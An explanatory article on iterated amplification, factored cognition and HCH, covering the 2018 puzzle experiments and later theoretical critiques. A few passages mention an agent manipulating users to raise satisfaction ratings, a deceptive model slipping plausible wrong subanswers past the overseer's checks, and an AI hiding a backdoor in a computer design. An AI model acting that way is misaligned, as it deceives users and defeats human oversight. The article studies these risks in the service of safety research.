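# Iterated amplification and factored cognition, from algorithmic puzzles to language models

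## What iterated amplification and factored cognition are

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge unaided. A person breaks such a task into easier parts, copies of the current model do the parts, the person combines the results into an answer, and the model then trains on that answer. Repeating the cycle is meant to produce a model that can handle increasingly hard tasks. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in online posts from 2016 onwards, and in October 2018 he and two colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published the first experiments. Some writers call the method iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

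Factored cognition, the broader idea behind iterated amplification, means splitting complex thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Each worker, whether a person or a machine, knows little about the rest of the work.

Both ideas belong to scalable oversight (also called amplified oversight), the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the field's aim as letting a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model.

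### The missing training signal

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how good its output is. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal comes from. For some tasks, a program can supply it, for instance by counting the score in a game of Go. For others, a person can supply it by demonstrating the task, such as labelling an image, or by judging attempts at it. The paper lists economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network as tasks for which neither a program nor a person can supply the signal.

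Their example is comparing two designs for a public transit system. A developer could train a model to imitate people's judgments of such designs, but those judgments may be far from the best possible. The developer could instead wait to see how real transit systems turn out, but each new data point would take ten years.

In such cases, developers usually pick a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what they want. For example, they might use user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. This becomes a problem when a system optimizes the proxy hard. An agent rewarded for reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The missing signal is therefore a safety problem as well as a limit on what AI can learn.

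Iterated amplification is an attempt to build a training signal for a hard question from the answers to easier ones. "Which transit design is better?" can be split into how useful each design is, what each costs and what could go wrong with it. Cost can be split again into construction, maintenance and effects that are harder to price, such as disruption to the city. Estimating construction cost then involves finding comparable projects and what they cost. The splitting continues until it reaches questions that a person, or a fairly weak model, can answer.

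### One round, step by step

Christiano (2016), in *Capability amplification*, gives a miniature case of a person getting a better answer out of a model than the model could give alone. With the training that the 2018 paper adds, one round goes like this:

1. The question is whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The model, asked directly, replies that it does not know.
2. The person asks the model a subquestion: how does one quantify solubility? The model answers that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
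3. That suggests two more subquestions. How much salt dissolves in a liter? 360 grams. How much sugar? 2 kilograms.
4. The person combines the subanswers: sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.
5. The original question and the combined answer become a training example. The model learns to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.

The amplification step is everything up to the combined answer: a person, or a stand-in for one, answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of the current model. The distillation step is the training at the end, which turns the slow system of person plus copies into one fast model. Breaking the question up is decomposition, and putting the subanswers back together is recomposition. If H is the person and Xₙ the model after n rounds, then

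Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₙ)).

To reduce the amount of human time needed, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the answers. This model then generates most of the training examples. It should need much less data than a model of the whole task, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

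The person also doesn't have to read all of a question's context, which is the background material that a worker or model can see while answering. Many questions have a large context. For example, a person can often split up a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document without reading the document, and pass on subquestions that each depend on a few pages of it.

The model and the amplified system can improve each other in turn. At first the model's answers are random, so the amplified system is about as good as the person alone. The person can still answer some questions without help, and the model learns to answer those. It can then help with easy subquestions, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those too. The amplified system stays a little ahead of the model throughout.

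*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares this to a recursive algorithm, with a base case and a rule for reducing harder cases to easier ones. A model that can add, multiply single digits and multiply by ten can work out 384 × 19 by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, then splitting those until it reaches products it can already compute. Running the full procedure can take a number of model calls that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If every question splits into three and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the whole tree holds 88,573 questions. Training the model between levels avoids having to run the whole tree. A new top-level example then requires asking only three subquestions of a model that can already handle the nine levels below.

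This saving depends on distillation working well, and it may not. Evans and colleagues note that a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single call, even when it trains on correct answers, and that in general an exponential tree of calls cannot be compressed into one. They suggest using the slower amplified system wherever the fast model is unreliable.

The demand on the amplification step looks much lighter. Christiano and colleagues say that the collaboration need not be efficient, as long as it helps at all: if ten copies together do 10 percent better than one, their joint answer is still worth learning from. The copies can work one after another, so a task that resists being done in parallel is no obstacle. They also have no office politics, since each copy trains only to solve the problem in front of it. (This is an argument about getting a useful signal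 in one round. It doesn't guarantee that the gains continue for ever.)

### The comparison with AlphaZero

The closest relative of this loop in ordinary machine learning is expert iteration, the method behind DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Christiano (2017) describes the parallel in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by that network, which finds better moves than the network would pick by itself. The network then trains to predict the result of the search. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better results for the network to train on.

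Unlike Go, iterated amplification has no external measure of what counts as better. A game of Go has a winner even when both players move at random, and the winner doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If the network learns a mistaken strategy, it loses. In iterated amplification, whether an answer is good depends on how the person chose the subquestions and weighed the subanswers, and the model has to learn that standard while it is learning to meet it. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the 2018 paper, contrasts reinforcing an existing training signal with building one from scratch.

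Because the method needs no external measure, it can be applied to transit planning, where nobody can write down the score. But it also lacks the check that game results give AlphaZero. In the discussion below Christiano's post, one participant granted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for running the 2018 experiments.

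### What must hold for the person's aims to survive

With no outside measure, the model can learn the person's aims only from how the person breaks questions down and combines the answers. To combine the answers about two transit designs, someone has to decide how much money a shorter wait is worth and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn these value judgments along with the skill.

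The argument that the person's aims survive many rounds is inductive, and it requires two conditions to hold in each round. If the current model serves the person's aims, then the person working with several copies of it must also serve them. The model trained on their joint answers must then learn to reproduce those answers without acquiring some other goal. If both conditions hold in every round and the first model served the person's aims, then the last one does too, however capable it has become.

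Neither condition is obviously true. Helpful parts can add up to an unhelpful whole when none of them has information about the whole's purpose. A commenter on the AlphaGo Zero post thought that making distillation safe was probably the hardest challenge of the approach, and doubted that a training method restricted enough to be trustworthy could compete with an unrestricted one. The same commenter quoted a 2017 estimate by Christiano that is hopeful for a research bet but rather low for a safety method. Christiano gave the basic strategy a chance of perhaps as high as 50 percent of eventually training benign agents at the state of the art.

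Ordinary mistakes matter as well as bad aims. If each answer depends on three subanswers, one wrong subanswer spoils the result, and errors are independent, then an error rate of 1 percent grows to about 3 percent after one round and nearly 9 percent after two. Real systems could do better, because a person may notice that two subanswers contradict each other. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls the accumulation of errors an important open question for the related method it proposes, and suggests reducing it with groups of agents or with agents trained to look for mistakes.

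### Factored cognition and HCH

Everything so far assumes that someone can split the task. Factored cognition is the study of that step alone. The name comes from Ought, a research non-profit that presented its project on the subject in spring 2018. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits Ought with proposing that a person decompose a difficult task into subtasks, each small enough to solve in a manageable time. Ought's *Factored Cognition* adds that the subtasks should be mostly independent.

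Researchers can test factored cognition without any machine learning, because every worker in the tree could be a person. Iterated amplification adds the distillation step, so that a model can replace a tree too large to run.

Ought was interested in small steps partly because it wanted to supervise reasoning. It distinguishes outcome-based systems, which developers train only on final results, from process-based systems, whose reasoning steps developers supervise directly. A supervisor can check only explicit steps, so Ought regards factored cognition as a prerequisite for supervising the reasoning of large language models.

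The strong version of the idea, the factored cognition hypothesis, holds that enough small, self-contained steps can match the best undivided thinking on the tasks that matter. Self-containment is the demanding requirement, because a worker who has spent a month on a problem knows a great deal that never gets written into a question or an answer. The hypothesis implies that a large enough tree of questions and answers can do without that knowledge.

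HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", takes factored cognition to its limit. Christiano introduced the idea in January 2016. In HCH, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that same person would answer it with the machine at hand. The person is then consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build this, but it precisely describes what a person's judgment might amount to with unlimited help.

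HCH also describes where iterated amplification is heading. If the first model outputs nothing, amplifying it once gives the person working alone. Amplifying again gives a person who can consult people working alone, and each further round adds a layer. *Capability amplification* says that under some simple mathematical assumptions this sequence converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH. If a tree of people working under the rules of a given amplification procedure could never do some task, then no number of rounds of that procedure will produce a model that can. Researchers can therefore argue about the method's limits by thinking only about people, and much of the theoretical dispute consists of objections to HCH.

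Christiano wrote his posts over several years. One week after OpenAI announced the paper, he began collecting them in a sequence called *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research.

### Two sibling methods

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in November 2018. In this method, people give feedback to train a reward model that scores an agent's output, and agents trained this way then help people evaluate the next, more capable agent. If that agent writes fantasy novels, the helpers might summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so that a person can grade a novel without reading all of it. Leike and colleagues call this an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

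In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in short alternating statements before a human judge. Its central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. An amplified system gives each of its subquestions to an independent copy of the model, whereas a debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can check.

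### Three claims that are easy to run together

The case for iterated amplification contains three claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the others.

One claim is that the training loop works once somebody has supplied a decomposition. It could still fail, because the model learns from its own earlier answers, the target keeps changing, and nothing outside the loop corrects the model. Christiano and colleagues tested this claim in 2018 on five algorithmic puzzles, using a hand-written program to do the decomposing. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. The researchers state that the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

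Claims that important tasks can be decomposed vary in strength. Evans and colleagues describe the strong assumption that people can break every task into slightly easier ones, all the way down. Christiano and colleagues require only that a person coordinating several copies of the model do better than one copy, and they point to human organizations, which often outperform individuals despite their frictions. OpenAI assumes that, given a piece of a task, a person can identify its smaller components, and that a person can do very small instances of the task, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Its example is defending a computer network, which splits into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The first two parts look like separate jobs, but whoever takes the third needs to know a good deal about both kinds of attack.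 If most of a task's difficulty lies in questions like the third, splitting it up has not made it much easier.

The remaining claim is that decomposition keeps the result supervised and honest, since every training answer comes from steps small enough for a person to understand. But the finished model doesn't take those steps, so a supervisor who checked them during training hasn't checked how the model produces its answers afterwards. Christiano and colleagues say that the method uses the decomposition only for training, and that the model may end up solving the task in a totally different way. They count this as an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

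## The 2018 training experiments on five algorithmic puzzles

Christiano and colleagues ran their 2018 experiments to see whether a model can learn from answers it helped produce, with no outside score to correct it. They also wanted to see how much more slowly it learns than a model trained on true answers.

The experiments used puzzles that ordinary computer programs already solve, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph. OpenAI said the researchers pretended not to know the direct solutions. The model learned only from small steps, and the researchers used the true answers only to grade it and to train a second model for comparison. A hand-written program replaced the person who splits up questions. OpenAI said it started this way because tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and a real person in the loop would have added complications. It planned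 to bring people in later.

### The puzzles

Each puzzle has a context, which is a set of randomly generated facts, and a family of questions about it. The size of the puzzle, N, ranges from 8 to 64. The decomposition program can't see the context, so it gets information by asking the model subquestions or by asking primitive questions, which are always answered correctly, directly from the puzzle's data.

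| Puzzle | Context | Typical question | How the program splits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation powering | A permutation, which is a rule that rearranges N elements | Where does x end up after k steps, for k from 2 to 63? | Ask where half the steps lead, then ask again from there; if k is odd, look up one more step |
| Sequential assignments | A table f that turns two numbers from 1 to 8 into one, and N definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, ask for the values of y and z, look up f(y, z) |
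| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits, with N values that are not zero | What do the values add up to over all strings that match `0**1**`? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1; ask for both sums and add them |
| Union find | N points joined into about √N separate trees, each with one labelled point | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way from x to the labelled point, then ask for the label from there |
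| Shortest path | N points and 2N one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the path, then ask for the distance from there |

The table simplifies the union find and shortest path rows. The paper gives the full procedure for shortest path, part of which doesn't break the question into anything smaller.

To find the distance from x to y, the program first checks whether x links directly to y. If it does, the answer is 1. Otherwise, the program queries the model for the first point after x on the path, checks that x links to that point, queries the model for the remaining distance, and adds 1.

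To find the first point on the path, the program asks the model that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbor of x. It discards any candidate that x doesn't link to. If both candidates remain, it asks for their distances and returns the closer one. If neither remains, it returns a random neighbor.

So even while the model's answers are noise, the program returns a real neighbor, and the model learns to name real neighbors. From then on the program can choose the better of two reasonable suggestions, and the model learns to make slightly better suggestions. This resembles the tree search in AlphaGo Zero, which improves on a network's first guess, more than it resembles splitting a multiplication into smaller ones. Evans and colleagues compare the procedure to a textbook recursion for the same problem, in which the distance from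 s to t is the smallest value of

distance(s, x) + distance(x, t)

over all points x next to t. The textbook version examines every such point. The 2018 program only ever compares two candidates at a time, and relies on many rounds of training to do the rest.

### A worked example

Permutation powering is the simplest puzzle to follow by hand. Take this permutation σ of eight elements:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
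| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ(x) | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The question is where element 1 ends up after 13 steps, written σ¹³(1). Since 13 is 6 + 6 + 1, the program proceeds like this:

1. It asks the model for σ⁶(1). The model answers 7.
2. It asks the model for σ⁶(7). The model answers 8.
3. It looks up σ(8), which is 5.
4. It returns 5.

Following the table one step at a time gives the same result: 1, 3, 6, 2, 8, 5, 7, 4, 1, 3, 6, 2, 8, 5.

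The 13th power therefore takes two calls to the model and one lookup, if the model can already compute 6th powers. A 6th power takes two 3rd powers, and a 3rd power takes three lookups and no calls to the model. Without a model that can compute any of these powers, the program would have to run the whole tree, making 2 × 2 × 3 + 1 = 13 lookups, as many as someone following the arrows. The full tree doubles in size with every extra binary digit in k, which is why OpenAI describes the effort of piecing everything together by hand as exponential. With a trained model, the 63rd power also takes two calls and one lookup.

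The example also shows how an error in one step can make the final answer wrong. If the model wrongly answers 4 in step 1, the program then queries σ⁶(4), gets the correct answer 5, looks up σ(5) and returns 7. Because 7 is also a valid element, the answer doesn't look wrong.

### How the training ran

Four processes ran at the same time:

1. *Recording the expert's decisions.* The system draws a question at random, and the decomposition program answers it with help from the current model. The system saves every decision along the way. In the example above, the record would contain the original question, the three subquestions with their answers (7, 8 and 5), and the final answer.
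2. *Training a predictor of the expert.* A second model learns from these records which subquestions the program asks and which final answer it gives.
3. *Generating answers.* The system draws many more questions. The predictor now does the program's job, again with help from the current model, and the system saves each question with its final answer.
4. *Training the model.* The model learns to give those final answers directly.

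Only the recording process calls the decomposition program. In the intended use, a person would do the decomposing, so the number of calls stands in for human time. The predictor has to keep learning because the model that gives it subanswers keeps changing. Early in training most of those subanswers are useless, and later most are correct.

Both the model and the predictor were versions of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The model read the whole context once and then answered a batch of questions about it. Reusing that reading for every question and subquestion made training about ten times faster. The predictor, like the program it imitated, saw only questions and answers, not the whole context.

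The researchers had to choose practice questions carefully, because a model that rarely practises one kind of subquestion will answer it badly, and will then do worse on every larger question that depends on that subquestion. For permutation powering, they first chose how many binary digits k should have, from two to six, and then filled in the digits after the first at random. Squares and cubes, on which the answers for all higher powers depend, therefore made up a fifth of the questions. Drawing k evenly from 2 to 63 would have reduced their share to about 3 percent, and more than half of the questions would have been about the 32nd power or higher.

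Training also followed a curriculum, meaning that it started with small puzzles and moved on to larger ones. It began at size 8. Whenever the model reached 85 percent accuracy, the size went up by one, until it reached 64. Half of the puzzles at any moment had the current size, and the rest were mostly smaller, so the model kept practising what it had learned. Accuracy here meant agreement with the amplified system's answers, so the curriculum needed no true answers. (Supervised learning needed a curriculum too. Without one, it couldn't learn these tasks in a reasonable time even from true answers.)

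To keep training stable, the copies of the model that answered subquestions used an average of the model's recent weights (the numbers that training adjusts), taken over about 1,000 batches of training data. If they had used the latest weights, a bad update could have immediately spoiled the answers that the model trained on next, making the model even worse. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that also trains a network on its own estimates, uses a slowly changing copy of the network for a similar reason. Early experiments suggested that the averaging made training more stable, and it didn't noticeably slow learning.

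### What the experiments found

The model learned all five puzzles. It needed somewhat more training steps than a model trained on true answers, a slowdown the paper describes as modest at worst. The researchers wanted this result, since OpenAI's stated goal was to match supervised learning with less information, and nobody expected to beat it.

Iterated amplification also used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to the model and the predictor, and the model trained on that answer about 10 times before the system discarded it. Producing an answer therefore took about as much computation as training on it. A separate machine produced the answers while the model trained, so the experiments took no more wall-clock time.

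The saving came in the number of calls to the decomposition program:

| Puzzle | Calls to the decomposition program |
| --- | --- |
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples for the same puzzles. If each call or label took a person one minute, the 24,000 calls for shortest path would take 400 hours, and ten million labels would take more than 80 working years.

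These figures count calls to the program and don't measure how much the model trained. Each run used 100,000 to 200,000 batches, with 50 puzzles per batch and, by the end, 64 or 128 questions per puzzle. Even allowing for smaller puzzles early on and the repeated use of each answer, the model probably trained on tens of millions of different questions. It needed about as much training as a supervised model, but the system could produce nearly all of the training answers itself.

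Union find and shortest path, the two puzzles with the more complicated decompositions, needed two to four times as many calls as the others. Five puzzles are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect more complicated decompositions to need more calls, since the predictor has more to learn. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, where predicting what a person would ask might itself take a high-quality language model.

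They still think that learning to decompose a task will usually be much easier than learning the whole task from labels, because splitting up a task with the model's help is strictly easier than solving it without help. It can't be harder, since anyone who can solve the task alone can ignore the help. How much easier it is depends on the task. A one-line rule was often enough to split up these puzzles, but few real tasks have such a rule.

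### Accuracy at each level of recursion

The paper tracks permutation powering level by level. Squares and cubes come first because the amplified system can work them out from lookups alone, and its accuracy on them quickly approaches 100 percent. Powers from 4 to 7 depend on the model having learned squares and cubes, powers from 8 to 15 on the level below, and so on up to powers from 32 to 63 at the fifth level.

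The model is always a little less accurate than the amplified system because it imitates that system imperfectly. The amplified system is slightly less accurate on the next level than the model is on the current one, because it needs several correct subanswers to get one answer right. Accuracy also drops each time the curriculum moves to a larger size and then recovers, which gives the curves a sawtooth shape.

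In this puzzle the losses stayed small enough for the model to master all five levels. But five is not many, and the model had the unusual advantage of almost unlimited practice on each one.

Richard Möhn looked at the same issue in a small follow-up from February 2020, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* ("SupAmp" is a nickname for the 2018 system). Möhn adapted the code to make the overseer, the amplified system that supplies the training answers, sometimes fail. The model became more reliable than its overseer, whereas in the 2018 paper the overseer was more reliable. The model probably did better because scattered errors have no pattern for it to learn, so training tends to smooth them out. A model can learn a consistent error as easily as the truth. Möhn called the result encouraging but warned that such a tiny model on such easy tasks yields few insights.

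### The simplifications that the researchers declared

Christiano and colleagues list four ways in which their experiments were simpler than the intended use. The best known is that a program replaced the person, so the results give no evidence that people can decompose real tasks. They also warn that even if people can, their methods may be too messy for a predictor to learn to imitate from a feasible number of examples.

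The experiments also used puzzles with known answers, which made them cheap to run and easy to grade. The method is meant for tasks without known answers, where researchers would have no independent way to tell whether the model's accuracy had stalled or drifted.

The model learned by imitating the amplified system. In many important applications, the researchers expect instead to learn a reward function from the amplified system's judgments and train the model to maximize it. That could bring back the problem of optimizing a proxy, which the method is supposed to solve. The puzzle experiments provide no evidence on whether amplification would still work with this kind of training.

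Finally, the researchers could start with a suitable set of practice questions. The model has to train on the questions people care about and on every subquestion that comes up while answering them. In a real application, someone would have to build that larger set, anticipating all the subquestions and deciding how much of the model's limited capacity each deserves. For example, the paper's outline for comparing two transit designs for a city includes questions about interest rates on municipal debt, the cost of getting passengers from the station to their door, and effects on the landscape.

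### What else the design fixed in advance

The puzzles were favorable in several other ways, which are missing from the list of simplifications and visible only in the details of the design.

The rules for combining answers in these puzzles were mathematically correct. For example, two 6th powers and one more step make a 13th power. Correct subanswers therefore guarantee a correct final answer, and the program only has to copy a symbol or add two numbers to combine them. As the method requires, the model's aim was implicit in the decomposition, but here that aim was the true answer. No theorem gives the same guarantee when a person weighs shorter waiting times against higher costs.

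Every chain of questions also ended in primitive questions, which always received correct answers, so errors could enter only through the model or the predictor. By contrast, the lowest level of the transit outline includes finding comparable projects and estimating what they cost. These are research tasks that a person or model could do badly.

The program's subquestions were complete as written. In permutation powering, two symbols name an element and a short string of binary digits gives the power. "What is σ⁶(7)?" means the same thing regardless of who asks it or why. A request to assess how reliable a bus line would be is less complete, because a useful answer depends on who will ride the bus and why the assessment is needed.

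More surprisingly, the copies of the model that answered the subquestions all had access to the entire context. Only the program and its predictor worked without it. The experiments therefore show that a program can split up questions about data it has no access to, but they don't test factored cognition in the sense of many workers who each know little about the rest. The contexts were small enough to give to every copy, with at most 128 facts of a few symbols each.

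The set of possible questions was also closed. One permutation of 64 elements, with powers from 2 to 63, allows 64 × 62 = 3,968 questions, and every subquestion is either one of those or a lookup. At full size, the other puzzles allow 64 questions for sequential assignments, 192 for union find, 665 for wildcard search and 8,192 for shortest path. The model had practised every kind of question it was given, but it still had to learn a general procedure rather than memorize answers, because each puzzle came with new random data and 64 elements have about 10⁸⁹ possible permutations.

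Evans and colleagues note that the 2018 experiments used a new model for each puzzle, so no model had to handle several kinds of decomposition. They also note that the decompositions mostly turned a problem into smaller problems of the same kind, whereas the three parts of the transit question (usefulness, cost and risk) require different skills.

The final tests also stayed within the sizes used in training, from 8 to 64, so they don't show whether the model could handle anything larger. Evans and colleagues suggested high-school mathematics as a next step to test this. On one dataset of such problems, an ordinary supervised Transformer answered 76 percent correctly when the quantities were within its training range and 50 percent when they were outside it. Evans and colleagues hoped to narrow that gap by breaking up the harder problems when answering them, as well as during training. When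 they wrote in July 2019, only the 2018 paper had implemented the method.

The program could answer "?" whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. In shortest path, if the model named a first point that x doesn't link to, the program returned "?" instead of passing on a false distance. The curriculum didn't count these answers towards the 85 percent, since a model can easily learn to predict "?" without mastering the puzzle. The program's check catches impossible subanswers because the rules of a graph are exact, but it misses plausible wrong ones, like the 4 in the worked example.

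This limit mattered little in 2018 because the wrong subanswers were accidental. Training did not reward the model for misleading the program, so the experiments tested the checks only against accidental errors. A deceptive model could name a real neighbor of x that leads to a longer path. That answer would pass the check on links, and the program would then have to rely on the same model for the distances it compares.

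The result still matters, because if training had collapsed under such favorable conditions, there would have been little reason to try it on anything harder. But it supports only the claim that a model can learn stably from its own amplified answers, with a reasonable amount of computation, when the decomposition is already correct and complete.

### The argument that real tasks would decompose

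Christiano and colleagues left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work, but they thought such a demonstration was likely to succeed. They argued that coordinating several copies of the model only has to help a little. For example, if some copies have already answered subquestions about a transit design, a copy that sees those answers should do better on the main question than one that has to make a snap judgment without them, so its answer is worth learning from.

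An appendix to the paper breaks the transit example into three levels of subquestions. The usefulness of a design is divided into the needs it serves, its capacity and its general performance. Needs are then divided by route and passenger group, and someone has to work out what matters most to each group, such as predictability or price. Performance is divided into breakdowns, speeds and waiting times. One of the questions about cost is how to trade immediate costs against distant ones, which leads to questions about interest rates and how much the city cares about the future compared with the present. The person combines the results, at first alone and later with the model's help.

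In this outline, the decomposition makes the work manageable, and the researchers propose that it can also define the task, because nobody has an outside measure of how good a transit system is. If such a measure existed, they note, developers could skip the human decomposition and let an AI search for whatever predicts the measure best.

The outline is a persuasive list of things to consider, and a planning department might well use a similar one. It's weaker as evidence about training, since nobody carried it out. The claim that subanswers help also assumes that they inform more than they mislead, and that the copy reading them can identify which ones matter. A confident but mistaken forecast of passenger numbers could easily make the final judgment worse than a snap one. The entries at the bottom of the outline are also still difficult. To find comparable projects, a worker has to know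 which features of this project are important, which is much of what the exercise is meant to establish.

The researchers also cite the success of human organizations as support, and it is good evidence that dividing up work can help. But people in an organization can ask what a request is for, point out that it's the wrong request, and spend months learning their part of the job. In the 2018 procedure, a copy of the model receives one question and returns one answer.

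## Theoretical arguments about which tasks can be decomposed

The researchers already had a working decomposition for each of the 2018 puzzles. Nobody has one for transit planning or scientific research, so theorists have asked what HCH, a hypothetical unlimited tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could do in principle.

### The case for an unlimited tree

The optimistic case assumes only that consulting copies helps at least a little in each round. If it does, enough rounds should add up to a large improvement.

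There is also a mathematical argument that HCH can carry out any computation. In a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, what a memory cell holds after a step depends only on what that cell and its two neighbors held just before (counting the machine's internal state as part of the cell it is reading). Suppose someone asks what cell 500 will hold after a million steps. The worker asks copies what cells 499, 500 and 501 held one step earlier, applies a fixed rule and answers. The copies do the same for the step before, and so on back to the starting input. No worker handles more than three symbols and a rule. The number of questions triples with every step, but HCH is hypothetical and has no limit on how many it can use.

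This argument is correct, but it shows only that the workers can run any program they are given, including a harmful one, without understanding what it does. Someone who wants the tree's answers to reflect the workers' judgment needs a stronger claim, that the tree can understand whatever a capable AI system understands.

### Universality

Christiano tried to make the stronger claim precise in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, a question-answering system is universal if it is better informed than any computation slightly less powerful than itself. The definition has three steps:

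1. *Find out what the system believes.* Ask it questions and take its answers at face value.
2. *Find out what the other computation believes.* It may not answer questions at all. A chess program only produces moves, but an observer can assume that it is trying to win and infer that it believes Black is winning. The universal system must be better informed under every reasonable interpretation of this kind.
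3. *Compare the two.* It would be too much to require the system to be closer to the truth on every question, since even someone who learns a true fact will shift the wrong way on some questions. Christiano instead asks which of the two an outside observer would trust.

Write E for the observer's expectations, E¹ for the system's and E² for the other computation's. Then E¹ dominates E² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of expectations,

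E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)].

For example, if E¹ puts the chance of rain at 30 percent and E² puts it at 80 percent, an observer who learns both figures settles on 30 percent.

The definition is meant for cases such as an AI system designing a computer with a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker take control of it. If the design shows that the AI system knows the backdoor will work, a universal overseer knows it too.

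Universality is a demanding requirement. An image classifier may rely on rules that nobody wrote or can explain, but that have worked on thousands of images. Their record is a good reason to trust them, so a universal overseer has to work out everything they imply about a new image. Christiano thought a tree could do this when the rules amount to ordinary deduction, because workers can check the premises against the data and follow the steps. An atom-by-atom simulation of a room is harder, since the workers would have to discover which arrangements of atoms correspond to what the people in the room are thinking. He worried most about opaque methods whose only justification is that they work.

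Christiano called the definition preliminary and didn't claim that HCH satisfies it. He thought none of the practical systems he listed would plausibly be universal without additional mechanisms. Supporters of amplification need universality to hold, but nobody has proved that it does for a tree of people.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long critique of capability amplification, and Christiano replied point by point.

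Yudkowsky mainly objected that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules well enough to hold a conversation in it. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use the language to order the dinner they want. Similarly, if a tree understands something that none of its workers do, the workers' good intentions have no obvious way to influence how the tree uses that understanding.

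Yudkowsky's test case was a tree of workers who each work for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that requires calculus. The only way he could see was for them to blindly operate a program that understood calculus. None of them could then tell whether the method was serving a good or bad purpose.

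Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful computation. But he argued that harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimization, such as searching for whatever answer the workers will approve of. His plan was to start with agents that do no such optimization and combine them in ways that don't introduce any. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

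This answers the objection only if the permitted methods are powerful enough. The Turing machine argument doesn't help here, because it relies on workers running programs they don't understand.

Yudkowsky also returned to amplification's lack of an outside score. His example was a network that plays Go slightly better the longer it runs. A developer could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps and continue from there. This saves time, but if the original network would stop improving at some point, so will its successors. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them has only a short time.

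Yudkowsky's remaining doubts concerned distillation. He argued that imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a program that plays Go just like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one that beats him. An inexact imitation might lose the qualities that made the person trustworthy. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He relied instead on a more capable overseer that could examine the model's reasoning, and on ways to make the model reliable. He said that if either proved impossible, he would largely give up hope for the approach.

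### Knowledge that nobody can put into steps

Some skills don't seem to consist of steps that people could write down. For example, if a tree of English-speaking workers has to translate a text from a language none of them knows, splitting the text into sentences doesn't help, because none of them can translate a sentence either.

Critics raised this case early, and Christiano recalled discussing it at a workshop in about 2016. He answered then that the tree could do the learning itself. Workers could go through a large collection of texts, count which words occur together, and propose and test rules of grammar. An unlimited tree could do this, but he later explained that a trained model probably couldn't, because the intermediate results, such as statistics about half of the texts, are too large for the model to memorize and take too much computation to work out again for each question.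 By early 2018, months before the puzzle experiments appeared, Christiano thought the method needed fundamental additions.

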